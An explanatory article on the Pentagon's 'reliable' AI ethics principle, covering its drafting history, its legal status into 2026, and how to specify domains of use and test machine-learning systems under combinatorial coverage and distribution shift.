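# The Pentagon's "reliable" AI principle: defined uses and testing across the life cycle

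## What the "reliable" principle says and where it came from

"Reliable" is the fourth of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) that the US Defense Department adopted on February 24, 2020. It requires every AI capability to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Department must test and assure the capability's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life cycle. The other four principles require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable and governable. All five apply to both combat and non-combat systems, from software that picks out vehicles in aerial video to programs that predict when an engine will need repair.

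The wording started with the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Department asked the board in July 2018 to propose principles. The board's October 2019 paper, *AI Principles*, lists consultations with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also took part, though the board noted that attendance implied no endorsement. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian executives scrutinized the draft for operational problems. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted an edited version four months after the board delivered its own.

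### The adopted text, clause by clause

The Department of Defense's press release of that day, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the full wording. The "reliable" principle is one sentence, and each of its clauses sets a separate requirement.

The principle begins with "explicit, well-defined uses". A defined use covers the task the Department has approved a capability for, who will operate it, and under what conditions. Finding surface ships in daylight satellite images, for trained analysts who check every detection, would be a defined use, but "maritime awareness" would be too vague. "Explicit" implies that someone has written the use down, and "well-defined" implies that a tester could tell whether a given situation falls within it.

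The principle next lists safety, security and effectiveness, which the press release does not define. In ordinary usage, safety concerns accidental harm to people and equipment. Security concerns deliberate interference, such as an adversary tampering with training data or painting a deck in a pattern that hides the ship from the software. Effectiveness is whether the system does the job the Department bought it for. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. The ship detector, for example, might do very well on ordinary images and still be easy to fool.

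"Testing and assurance" are two activities. Testing produces measurements, and assurance is the reasoning used to decide from those measurements whether to accept the system for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often set out this reasoning as a structured argument called an assurance case. If the detector finds 94 of 100 ships in a trial, someone still has to determine whether those ships resemble the ones the fleet will meet and whether six misses are tolerable.

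The last clause extends all of this across the "entire life-cycles" of AI capabilities, from requirements and design through fielding and updates to retirement, so a single acceptance test before delivery would not satisfy it.

### How models learn, and how the Department tests

Some background on machine learning helps explain the life-cycle clause. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To make a model that recognizes ships, developers train it on images people have labeled instead of writing rules for what a ship looks like. A training program runs the images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. This is called supervised learning; other methods use unlabeled data or rewards. The finished model depends heavily on its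 examples, and therefore on the training distribution, the statistical population from which the developers drew them.

The Defense Innovation Board separates offline learning, where developers freeze the model after training, from online learning, where the model keeps adjusting to new inputs while in use. In a common middle course, developers periodically train a frozen model on new data and release the result as a new model.

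Each arrangement requires different work from testers. A frozen model in the field is the same version they tested, although its surroundings may change. Retraining produces a new version, which calls for regression testing, or rerunning earlier tests to see whether the change broke anything. An online learner can drift from the tested version from one day to the next. The board concluded that continually learning systems would have to be verified at runtime, on the system itself, and that this would be quite unlike the Department's existing practice.

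That existing practice, called test and evaluation, developed around ships, aircraft and missiles. It involves measuring a system in trials, then judging the results against the system's requirements and mission. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. Operational testing has typical users try the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing.

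Verification and validation apply to both kinds of testing. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks, in the most realistic environment available, whether it meets the sponsor's actual need. A ship detector could meet a specification of 90 percent detection and still fail validation because the software takes a minute to produce an answer that the watch officer needs in two seconds.

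### Two meanings of "reliable"

Engineers had a technical meaning for "reliability" long before the Department put the word in an ethics document. It is the probability that an item performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. If *T* is the time until the item fails, its reliability at time *t* is

R(t) = P(T > t)

and where failures arrive at a constant rate λ, this becomes R(t) = e^(−λt). A radio that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a 100-hour mission.

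The principle uses the word more broadly, without reference to time to failure. The Defense Innovation Board's commentary describes reliable AI systems as those that "appropriately, safely, and robustly act within their domain". A frozen model doesn't wear out, and its computer may run for months without a fault while the model mislabels every ship in fog. An engineer could count each wrong label as a failure and calculate a rate, but the rate would hold only for the mix of images in the trial. Both meanings therefore depend on stated conditions, which is why the principle puts defined uses before testing.

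The Department's other terms have similar problems. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the five principles are not enough to guide development, acquisition and operations, and treats setting standard definitions as one of the foundational tasks that remain.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

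The Department edited almost every substantive phrase of the board's draft. The table compares the two versions of "reliable" and shows the main changes to "traceable", the principle on understanding and documenting AI systems.

| Part of the text | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | Department of Defense, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: subject | "DoD AI systems should have" | "The Department's AI capabilities will have" |
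| Reliable: scope | "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Reliable: qualities | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Reliable: duty | "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
| Reliable: extent | "across their entire life cycle within that domain of use" | "within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles" |
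| Traceable: who must understand | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| Traceable: what the duty attaches to | "DoD's AI engineering discipline" | "The Department's AI capabilities" |

Little explanation for the changes from the draft is documented. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Department's AI office at the time, took questions on the day of adoption. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the Department, and said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft. He defended "relevant personnel" more specifically, calling it broader than "technical experts". Navy Times reports no separate explanation for any of the edits to "reliable", so their practical effect can only be inferred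 from the wording.

The change of scope from a "domain of use" to "uses" is probably the most important. A domain of use is a range of operating conditions, such as sensors, weather, terrain and type of adversary, while a use can be just a task. An office that writes "detect vehicles in overhead imagery" has named a use, and may believe it has met the principle without mentioning snow or camouflage. The draft wording would have made that omission harder to miss. However, "uses" more naturally covers the purpose and the user, which a domain need not identify, and the plural allows one capability to have several approved uses. A careful program office would write down the task and the conditions under either text, but a hurried one could more easily omit the conditions under the adopted text. The board had conceded that domains can be very hard to define for some learning systems, which may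 have made the simpler word attractive, though nobody appears to have given that as the reason.

A robust system keeps working when its inputs are odd, degraded or hostile, and the board wanted tests to ensure that anomalous inputs do not drastically change a system's behavior. Effectiveness is a familiar idea in operational testing, where it concerns whether a system accomplishes its mission. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" therefore fits Shanahan's account of lawyers adapting the text to the Department's language. The change also adds something the draft lacked, since a robust system can still be useless. But average results can hide a weakness, because a detector that succeeds in 95 percent of trials looks effective even if all its failures occur in one kind of weather. How well tests of effectiveness also cover robustness depends on how much bad weather and enemy interference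 the testers include in the trials.

In the duty clause, changing "should" to "will" turned the advisory board's advice into a commitment by the Department. But changing "tested and assured" to "subject to testing and assurance" weakened the requirement from reaching a result to going through a process. The clause does not specify what follows if that process goes badly or is unfinished when a commander asks for the system. Officials closed part of this gap orally at the 2020 press briefing. Route Fifty's *Pentagon outlines AI ethics principles* reports that they stressed the Department would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles.

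Neither version specifies how much testing is enough. In its commentary, the board calls for a higher level of assurance when lives depend on a system, and says "less or even no assurance" may be enough when no one's life, well-being or property is at risk. The adopted sentence covers every AI capability without distinguishing them by risk. In practice, the Department can still test some systems more than others, because both brief and lengthy trials count as testing.

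Shanahan's description of "traceable" is accurate but incomplete. "Relevant personnel" can include operators, commanders, program managers and lawyers, which fits the board's commentary that commanders, operators and legal advisers should understand the technologies under their authority. But the edit may also have weakened the principle. Under the draft, people with technical training would understand the Department's systems. Under the final text, the Department decides who is relevant and what level of understanding is appropriate to them, so a short course for operators could pass as compliance. The duty also now applies to how the Department develops and deploys its capabilities rather than to the engineering discipline as a whole, which makes compliance easier to check on a given project.

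A change to the "governable" principle suggests that the lawyers' edits could affect substance, which is a reason to treat the "spirit and intent" claim with some caution. The draft called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that show unintended escalatory or other behavior. The final text keeps the ability to disengage or deactivate but drops the words about humans, automation and escalation. Navy Times singled out this change as potentially contentious.

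### The principle's legal weight

In the defense authorization act for 2019, Congress had made a senior official responsible for developing ethical and legal policies on the Department's AI, but left their content to the Department. Esper adopted the principles by memorandum. The board's first recommendation had been to formalize them through official channels and issue policies that would make them last.

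A memorandum from the secretary carries authority within the Department, but it is not part of the formal series of directives and instructions that set standing policy and procedure. The Department does have a directive on autonomous weapons. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update it.

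Contractors faced even less pressure at first. Shanahan told reporters in 2020 that the Department wanted "non-obligatory language in contracts" asking companies how they planned to address the principles, and Route Fifty quotes him as ruling out enforcement "at the beginning of it". In a remark published in AI.mil's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*, he called creating the principles the easy part and implementing them the hard part. By October 2020 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was arguing in *AI Ethical Principles* that Shanahan's center needed more authority and resources if the principles were to endure.

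In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles in a second memorandum and set out six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out, under the label Responsible AI. The tenets are governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the responsible-AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. Two of them relate closely to "reliable". The tenet on warfighter trust includes a framework for testing, verification and validation with real-time monitoring, and requirements validation means writing responsible-AI considerations into what the Department asks a system to do.

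The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (2022) broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices, but it did not settle how binding the tenets are. Alissa Czyz directed a 2026 review of the subject at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. She told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the 2021 document is "a memo" and "not a department instruction", though the Department has signaled that its staff should carry it out.

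### The offices, and where things stand in late 2026

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was first responsible for the principles. In 2022 that responsibility passed to the new Chief Digital and AI Office, which absorbed the center along with the Defense Digital Service, the Advana data platform and the chief data officer's role. According to Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*, the new office became fully operational on June 1 of that year and reported directly to the deputy secretary, and its first leadership team included a chief of AI assurance, Jane Pinelis.

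On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office one level down, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The stated purpose was to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Since September 2025, an executive order has also allowed "Department of War" as a secondary designation for the Defense Department, as the same note explains.

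The Department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change follows a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the order requires no changes to existing regulations or contracts, and the office's programs continue. Cameron Stanley, who took over in January 2026, still leads the office.

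The principles were still Department policy in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, describes Responsible AI in the present tense as the approach that implements the five principles. It says the Chief Digital and AI Office oversees this approach and the military services and defense agencies carry it out, and it found their compliance uneven. The Department's 2020 press release is now in a "historical collection" on its website, under a warning that some information may be outdated, but this archive label is not evidence that the principles were repealed.

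Policy around the principles shifted in January 2026, when the secretary issued a strategy that puts speed first. As GAO summarizes it, Responsible AI now involves using models free of usage-policy constraints (a supplier's limits on what a customer may do with a model) that could limit lawful military applications. The Department must still define each use and test within it, but without those constraints it has one fewer outside source for defining uses.

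Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security brings back the word "robust", which the Department cut in 2020. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "assurance" as one of the memorandum's four pillars, which calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The evidence for the weeks since the renaming is less direct. The Marine Corps told personnel in an October 23 message that responsible-use rules do not change with the terminology, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites Military.com. The office has also redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reported on November 24, in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that experts were urging the Pentagon to share more about the office with the public, as it had under the office's old name.

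## Specifying a domain of use

A project might begin with a purpose such as "help analysts find enemy vehicles in drone video". This is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which vehicles count, how many the software may miss or whether it has to work at night. Someone has to settle these points in writing before testers can pass or fail the software. The points about operating conditions, such as night use, make up the domain of use.

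### From a purpose to a specification

For a hypothetical detector of military trucks in drone video, the task might be to draw a box around every military truck in view, parked or moving. The program office would still have to decide whether a burned-out truck counts, or an old army truck that a farmer now drives. The people who label the training images and the people who score the tests need the same answer, or the scorers will mark correct boxes as errors.

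The users might be trained image analysts who review every box the system draws before a report goes out. The choice of users affects how many errors the office can accept. An analyst can reject a false box in a few seconds, but a false box that went straight to a weapon could kill someone.

The environment, the sensor and the adversary supply the conditions. Six factors describe them for the truck detector:

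| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | desert, grassland, forest, town | 4 |
| Season | summer, spring or autumn, winter | 3 |
| Light | day, twilight, night | 3 |
| Altitude | low, medium, high | 3 |
| Sensor | visible-light camera, infrared camera | 2 |
| Concealment | none, partial cover, camouflage netting | 3 |

Each value needs a boundary that two testers would apply the same way. "Low" could be defined as under 500 meters, and "partial cover" as branches or a roof hiding up to half of the truck.

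The required performance might be to find 90 percent of the trucks, with no more than one false box in ten minutes of video. The office also has to specify whether 90 percent is an average or a minimum for each terrain and season. Comparisons with human performance are hard to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of an ambiguous requirement. It could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. Human performance also varies widely on the tasks the Department is likely to give to AI, so it does not provide a stable baseline. The guidebook encourages testers to get involved while the requirements are still being written, because a requirement that is testable in principle can still need more trials than a program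 can run.

The specification should also list prohibited conditions. For the truck detector, these could be rain, fog, falling snow, flights above the "high" band, and use without an analyst. If the document didn't mention fog, a unit in the field could reasonably assume it was allowed to use the detector in fog.

Requirements writers can add too much detail or remove too much. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. One team writes that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but these requirements conflict because the tool is an object. Replacing "objects" with a list doesn't help much, because no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Another team removes each behavior as untestable or too vague,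 leaving the designer with almost nothing to work from.

According to the Department, part of the problem is that planners are used to crewed systems, whose planning documents have always left many assumptions unstated because people could infer them. An analyst knows without written instructions that a truck under snow is still a truck, but the developers of a detector have to include snow-covered trucks in the training data, and they will only do so if they know that the domain includes snow.

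### Conditions of operation and concepts of employment

Engineers working on automated cars call the conditions part of a specification the "operational design domain". SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines it in J3016, its classification of driving automation, as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed. These can include geography, weather, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. A carmaker might limit a system to divided highways in dry weather at speeds below 60 kilometers per hour. When the car is about to leave those conditions, either the driver has to take over or the car has to come to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation. SAE's highest level is for systems without such limits.

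Military test guidance focuses more on the concept of employment. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense defines this as a description "in broad terms" of how forces will apply a technology to a particular mission, task or procedure. The concept of employment for the truck detector would describe a drone crew flying a route, the software marking possible trucks, an analyst confirming them and a report going to a headquarters. An operational design domain for the same detector would consist of the six factors, with their boundaries and exclusions.

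Each document can be complete and still lack what the other provides. A list of terrains and altitudes doesn't show whether the analyst is fresh or in the tenth hour of a shift. The AI guidebook covers the human side well, noting that some people trust automated systems too much and others too little, and that a concept of employment can address this by training users or restricting who may use the system. If a human is supposed to catch the system's errors, testers should check that the person can still do so when overworked, tired or bored.

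However, a concept of employment can describe the people and the workflow in detail without mentioning snow. This matters because the Department of Defense, in the same guidebook, calls the "reliable" principle "essentially a mandate" for AI-enabled systems to have a concept of employment with explicit, well-defined uses. That reading fits the adopted word "uses" better than the draft's "domain of use". The guidebook also describes concepts of employment as the most specific military concepts, detailed enough to inform a program's requirements. A good one could therefore include the operating conditions, but the definition doesn't require them.

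The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook comes closer to the carmakers' idea. It uses "performance envelope" to mean the range of inputs within which a system should perform. Under the guidebook, testers should break a mission down until they understand what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. The guidebook covers systems that act physically and excludes decision aids such as the truck detector, but the advice suits both. Neither guidebook is binding the way a directive would be.

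A car company can choose where to launch its vehicles, keep them out of the snow for years, and add a city when the tests support it. A brigade commander usually has much less choice about where and in what season to use a system.

### Combinatorial coverage

Multiplying the number of values for each factor gives the number of distinct conditions in the truck detector's domain:

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 648

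Flying a drone over trucks in all 648 combinations would take a long time. Testers can instead require every *pair* of values to appear together in at least one test, such as forest with winter, winter with infrared, or infrared with netting. The six factors form 15 pairs. Terrain and season contribute 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of values, season and light contribute 3 × 3 = 9, and all 15 together contribute 134.

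One flight covers 15 of those pairs at once, so the number of flights can be small. These 12 are enough to cover all 134:

| Flight | Terrain | Season | Light | Altitude | Sensor | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desert | summer | day | low | visible | none |
| 2 | desert | spring/autumn | twilight | medium | infrared | partial |
| 3 | desert | winter | night | high | infrared | netting |
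| 4 | grassland | summer | twilight | medium | visible | netting |
| 5 | grassland | spring/autumn | night | high | visible | none |
| 6 | grassland | winter | day | low | infrared | partial |
| 7 | forest | summer | day | high | visible | partial |
| 8 | forest | spring/autumn | twilight | low | visible | netting |
| 9 | forest | winter | night | medium | infrared | none |
| 10 | town | summer | night | low | infrared | partial |
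| 11 | town | spring/autumn | day | medium | visible | netting |
| 12 | town | winter | twilight | high | visible | none |

No smaller set would work, because terrain and season alone form 12 pairs and each flight covers only one pair. The number of trucks to film on each flight is a separate question of sample size.

Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a set of tests or data contains. The 12 flights cover all pairs but less than 2 percent of full conditions. Testers who accept this are assuming that most failures need only one or two conditions to trigger them. If the detector fails whenever it sees netting through the infrared camera, flight 3 might expose the problem. If it fails only when netting, winter and forest occur together, the 12 flights will miss it, because no flight has all three. The domain contains 528 such triples, and 12 flights can cover at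 most 240 of them.

Excluding a use can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose early trials show that the visible-light camera is useless at night. Ruling out night use of that camera would remove 108 of the 648 conditions, and the testers would replace flight 5.

The same count works on training data, where it can show gaps before anyone flies a test. The developers tag each image or clip with its six values, list the combinations present, and compare them with the combinations in the domain:

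coverage = combinations in both the data and the domain ÷ combinations in the domain

Suppose the developers have an archive from two test ranges, one desert and one grassland. The crews filmed in every season except winter and at every hour except night, from all three altitudes, with both cameras, and never used netting. Even if the archive contains every combination of the values it does have, its coverage falls quickly as the combinations get longer:

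| What the developers count | In the domain | In the archive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| Pairs of values | 134 | 70 | 52% |
| Full conditions | 648 | 96 | 15% |

The 64 missing pairs show what to film in the next round. In this case, a glance at the archive would have revealed the main gaps, since it has no winter footage. Pair counts are more useful when every value is present but some combinations are missing. If all the winter footage came from the infrared camera, a check of single values would find nothing wrong, but a check of pairs would show that the model has never been given a visible-light image of a truck in winter.

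The operational test office sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which includes a project on data coverage called the Coverage of Data Explorer.

Coverage is a seriously limited measure of data because a single frame is enough to count a combination as covered. It also differs from representativeness, the degree to which the data resemble what the system will encounter in the field. Developers of machine-learning models normally aim for a training set that is statistically similar to field conditions. The Department of Defense cautions that for missions where a system must work on very rare events, this similarity is not enough and "may be counterproductive". If one truck in a thousand sits under netting in a winter forest, a representative sample of 5,000 trucks will contain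 about five such trucks. Developers would have to collect extra examples or generate synthetic ones. Synthetic images can cause problems too, because a model may respond to features that a person would ignore.

Six factors are also very few. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense lists ten for weather alone, including humidity, sun angle and wind. It then adds terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces, and estimates that an autonomous system could face "billions to trillions of combinations". Adding 15 factors of three values each to the truck detector example would raise the number of conditions from 648 to about 9.3 billion, but the number of pairs would rise only to 1,889. This slower growth is the main attraction of pairwise coverage, although as the number of conditions grows, the tester has to assume that the system works in more conditions that haven't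 been tested.

### Where specifications break down

In its 2019 commentary on the "reliable" principle, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that "defining the domain of use can be incredibly difficult". The board gave this as one reason traditional testing is insufficient for some machine-learning systems, particularly those that are probabilistic, complex and continually learning, and it called for new research and standards. The board's own draft of the principle therefore asked for something that, for some systems, the board didn't think anyone yet knew how to do.

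Continual learning makes the problem worse because the conditions a system can handle may change while it is in use. The Department of Defense gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Brown terrain that used to be inside the vehicle's domain may now be outside it, even though nobody has edited the specification.

Much of the difficulty applies to frozen models too. Scenes that meet the same named conditions can look very different to a camera. "Forest, winter, day, low, visible, none" fits both a green truck beside snow-covered pines and a white truck on brown mud among bare birches. A high-definition color frame contains about 6.2 million numbers, and the specification describes it with six words. People can ignore most of the variation within a category, but models often cannot. According to the Department of Defense,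 machine-learning systems are so sensitive to small changes in input that testers generally have to sample the possible inputs more densely than for other software. Two images in the same cell of the table can therefore produce different results, so a pass on one flight is weaker evidence about its cell than it appears.

The list of factors may also omit a factor that affects the model's performance. Terrain and season are on the list because people notice them, but a model may depend on something else, such as tire tracks, video compression, or the paint on the trucks at one test range. The autonomy guidebook describes a vision component that might "recognize" stop signs by a certain shade of red and order the vehicle to stop whenever it sees that shade. No one specifying that vehicle's domain would think to list red awnings. Combinatorial coverage wouldn't reveal the omission, because it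 counts only combinations of listed factors and can reach 100 percent even when an important factor is missing.

The Defense Innovation Board recommended writing down the assumptions behind a system, including those about its operating environment, sensors, data and algorithm. This record gives an investigator somewhere to start when the system fails. It also lets a new user see, for instance, that all the trucks in the training data were the same color, but it won't uncover a factor nobody has thought of.

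Adversaries can deliberately change the conditions a detector faces, a problem that road engineers mostly don't have. An enemy who learns that the detector misses trucks under netting will put more trucks under netting. The specification might still list the right values while their frequencies change completely, which is one form of distribution shift (a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it meets in use). An enemy can also introduce a value that the specification doesn't list. The AI guidebook mentions patches and camouflage patterns that confuse image-recognition models but not human vision, and none of the three concealment values in the example covers these. Testers can add a category for deliberate deception, but can fill it only with tricks they know about or can devise.

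Connecting systems to each other multiplies the cases again. Two drones watching the same scene share its terrain, season, light and concealment, which allow 108 combinations. Each drone also has six possible combinations of altitude and sensor, so the pair can face 108 × 6 × 6 = 3,888 conditions. Three drones can face 23,328. These counts understate the problem because one system's errors may become another's inputs. For example, a program that plans routes around enemy trucks will treat a false box as a real one. The Defense Innovation Board wanted testers to examine such layered systems as a whole, including what happens when a part fails. It acknowledged that adequate testing of them "may in fact be impossible", given the number of possible states and the unpredictable places in which they would operate.

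### Narrow and broad domains

An office can reduce most of these problems by approving a narrower range of uses. If it limits the truck detector to deserts in summer daylight, only altitude, sensor and concealment still vary, and the number of conditions falls from 648 to 18. Testers could run flights in all 18 several times and have a fairly good idea of how the detector performs in each.

Wars tend to require uses outside a narrow domain. The Department of Defense illustrates this with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques and used the bomb for that too. The guidebook predicts similar demands on autonomous systems. A surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS, built for a low-intensity conflict, might have to fly where an enemy is jamming GPS. A ground vehicle built for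 well-marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads without markings.

The bomb is an encouraging precedent only up to a point. The crews changed how they used it, and they could see whether they were hitting anything. A truck detector that is no longer being trained will not adapt to winter. The analysts can adapt by trusting it less, but their job is harder than the aircrews' because nothing on the screen marks a missed truck.

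Broad domains have the opposite weakness. An office that approves the detector for all 648 conditions after testing 12 is vouching for it in 636 conditions where nobody has flown it. The office may be right about most of them, but a commander can't tell from the approval which conditions are supported by evidence. Broad requirements can also cost money, since developers may spend months making the detector work in winter forests for a unit that will operate only in the desert.

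The autonomy guidebook recognizes that commanders may send a system into conditions it can't handle, or leave it behind when it would have worked. Burdensome or outdated test procedures can add to the second problem by delaying a useful change.

A reasonable compromise is to start with a narrow domain and widen it as evidence comes in. The Department of Defense describes a version of this called task-based certification, which resembles how the military qualifies people for simple tasks before harder ones. Evaluators certify a system for particular tasks in realistic scenarios, withhold certification where there is too little evidence, and extend it as the system improves. The truck detector might start with deserts and grassland by day, then add night after a successful trial with the infrared camera. The method requires a lot of scenarios, simulation tools and expert time, and judging complex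 tasks involves some subjectivity. It also works only if testing continues after the first approval, and a unit under pressure may not wait for those tests.

However broadly an office defines the domain, people need to be able to tell when they have reached its limits. A drone crew can check the altitude and see whether it is dark, but it can't tell whether a truck is under netting without first finding the truck. Excluding netting from the domain would therefore protect nobody. The office has to test the detector against netting and tell analysts how often it misses, or warn them that there may be trucks in the forest even when the detector finds none. The Defense Innovation Board wanted high-risk systems to detect when they had left their domain and then ask a human for guidance or stop.

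### Off-label use

The board applied the term "off-label use" to AI from medicine, where it means prescribing an approved drug for a purpose outside its approval. Off-label use of the truck detector could involve a new task, such as counting refugees' vehicles, or new conditions, such as fog. It could also involve new users, such as a targeting team that acts on the detector's boxes without an analyst. Off-label use usually starts with a decision, but a unit can also leave the domain unintentionally, for example when winter arrives early.

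That decision can be sensible. Aircrews who dropped the GBU-12 on moving vehicles were effectively using it off-label, and they had good reasons. The risk is that people apply the old test results to the new use. A targeting team can infer very little about how a system will perform without an analyst from a 90 percent detection rate achieved with an analyst checking each box. If a commander has to go off-label in an emergency, the specification still helps show which parts of the new use are supported by evidence.

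The Defense Innovation Board suggested that some systems keep records of who used them and for what purpose, which would let the Department find off-label use and limit the harm. It also pointed to the practice of listing a dataset's potential and off-label uses in its documentation. Both measures work best when a person knowingly uses a system for a new purpose.

They work less well for what software engineers call "undeclared consumers", which the board mentions in a footnote. These are other systems that use a program's output without the program's owners knowing. A logistics program might start reading the truck detector's boxes to estimate enemy fuel supplies, and a planning tool might then read those estimates. Nobody on the detector's team approved either use, and nothing unusual would appear in the log of human users.

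## Why a tested machine-learning system can fail outside its training distribution

A unit can use the truck detector exactly as approved and still get much worse results than the testers did. The domain of use is a written list of conditions, while the training distribution depends on which images the developers managed to collect. Snow-covered ground, for example, might be inside the domain but almost absent from the training images. Testing often misses this because developers tend to take test images from the same archive as the training images. Even an independent test set, which shares no examples with the training data, will have no winter footage if the archive has none.

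### What a test score covers

Within its limits, a test score is strong evidence. Suppose testers pick n scenes at random and record the share that the detector gets right. If A is the detector's accuracy over the whole population of scenes and Â is the measured share, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|Â − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 1,000 scenes, the right-hand side is about 5 percent when t is 0.043, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that their score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy, even without knowing how the model works.

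The test scenes have to be independent of one another, and thousands of nearly identical frames from one flight are not. The scenes also have to come from the same population as those the detector will encounter in use. If they don't, a larger test of the same kind won't help. Testing on a million desert scenes would measure accuracy in the desert to within a fifth of a percentage point but leave accuracy in snow unknown.

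An average can hide the problem even when the test includes some snow. As an illustration, suppose the detector correctly determines whether a scene contains a military truck in 95 percent of scenes without snow and 30 percent of scenes with snow on the ground. If 2 percent of the test scenes have snow, the overall score is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30% = 93.7%

This passes a 90 percent requirement. A unit then takes the detector north in January, where 60 percent of scenes have snow:

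0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 30% = 56%

Both calculations use the same model, with the same accuracy in each kind of scene. Each additional percentage point of snowy scenes lowers the detector's average accuracy by 0.65 points, so it falls below 90 percent once about 8 percent of scenes have snow.

With a more detailed report of the same test, the unit would have seen that the detector performed poorly in snow. Of the 1,000 scenes, 20 had snow, and the detector got about 6 of them right. Twenty scenes give only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy of about 12 to 54 percent, but even the top of that range is far below the requirement.

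### Changes in inputs, classes and labels

Statisticians separate distribution shifts according to which part of the data changes. If x is an image and y is its correct label, the probability of meeting the two together can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The snow example is a covariate shift, which means the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. Snowy images become more common, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. If the test data include enough snowy images, testers can predict the new accuracy by reweighting the old results, as in the 56 percent calculation. They can't do this if the test set has no snowy images, because they have no snow result to reweight.

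In a label shift, the mix of classes, P(y), changes, while each class looks the same as before. Suppose the detector correctly flags 90 percent of image patches with a truck and wrongly flags 5 percent of patches without one. If half the patches in the test contain trucks, about 95 percent of its flags are correct. On a patrol where only one patch in 100 contains a truck, about 15 percent are correct, even though both error rates are the same as in the test. An analyst would spend most of their time rejecting false flags. Developers can partly correct for this by raising the score a patch needs to be flagged, but the detector will then miss more trucks.

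A concept shift changes the relation between input and label, P(y | x). If an enemy starts moving ammunition in white delivery vans, an image that was correctly labeled "civilian" last month now needs a different label. The images may look the same as before, so comparing them with old ones won't reveal the change. Someone has to find out what the vans are carrying and relabel the data.

Deployments usually involve several of these shifts at once. Moving a detector from one war to another can change the background, the proportion of vehicles that are military, and what counts as a military vehicle.

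### A bound on error in new conditions

The best-known attempt to limit the damage mathematically comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a developer who has plenty of labeled data from a "source" domain but few or no labels from the "target" domain where the model will work. For the truck detector, the source could be the snow-free archive and the target a northern winter. If a model h answers only yes or no, its error rate in the target domain satisfies

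ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the model's error rate in the source domain, which an ordinary test measures. In the example it is 5 percent.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how differently the two domains can separate one model from another. Take any two models, h₁ and h₂, that the developers' method could have produced, and compare how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest difference over all such pairs:

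d(S, T) = 2 sup |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

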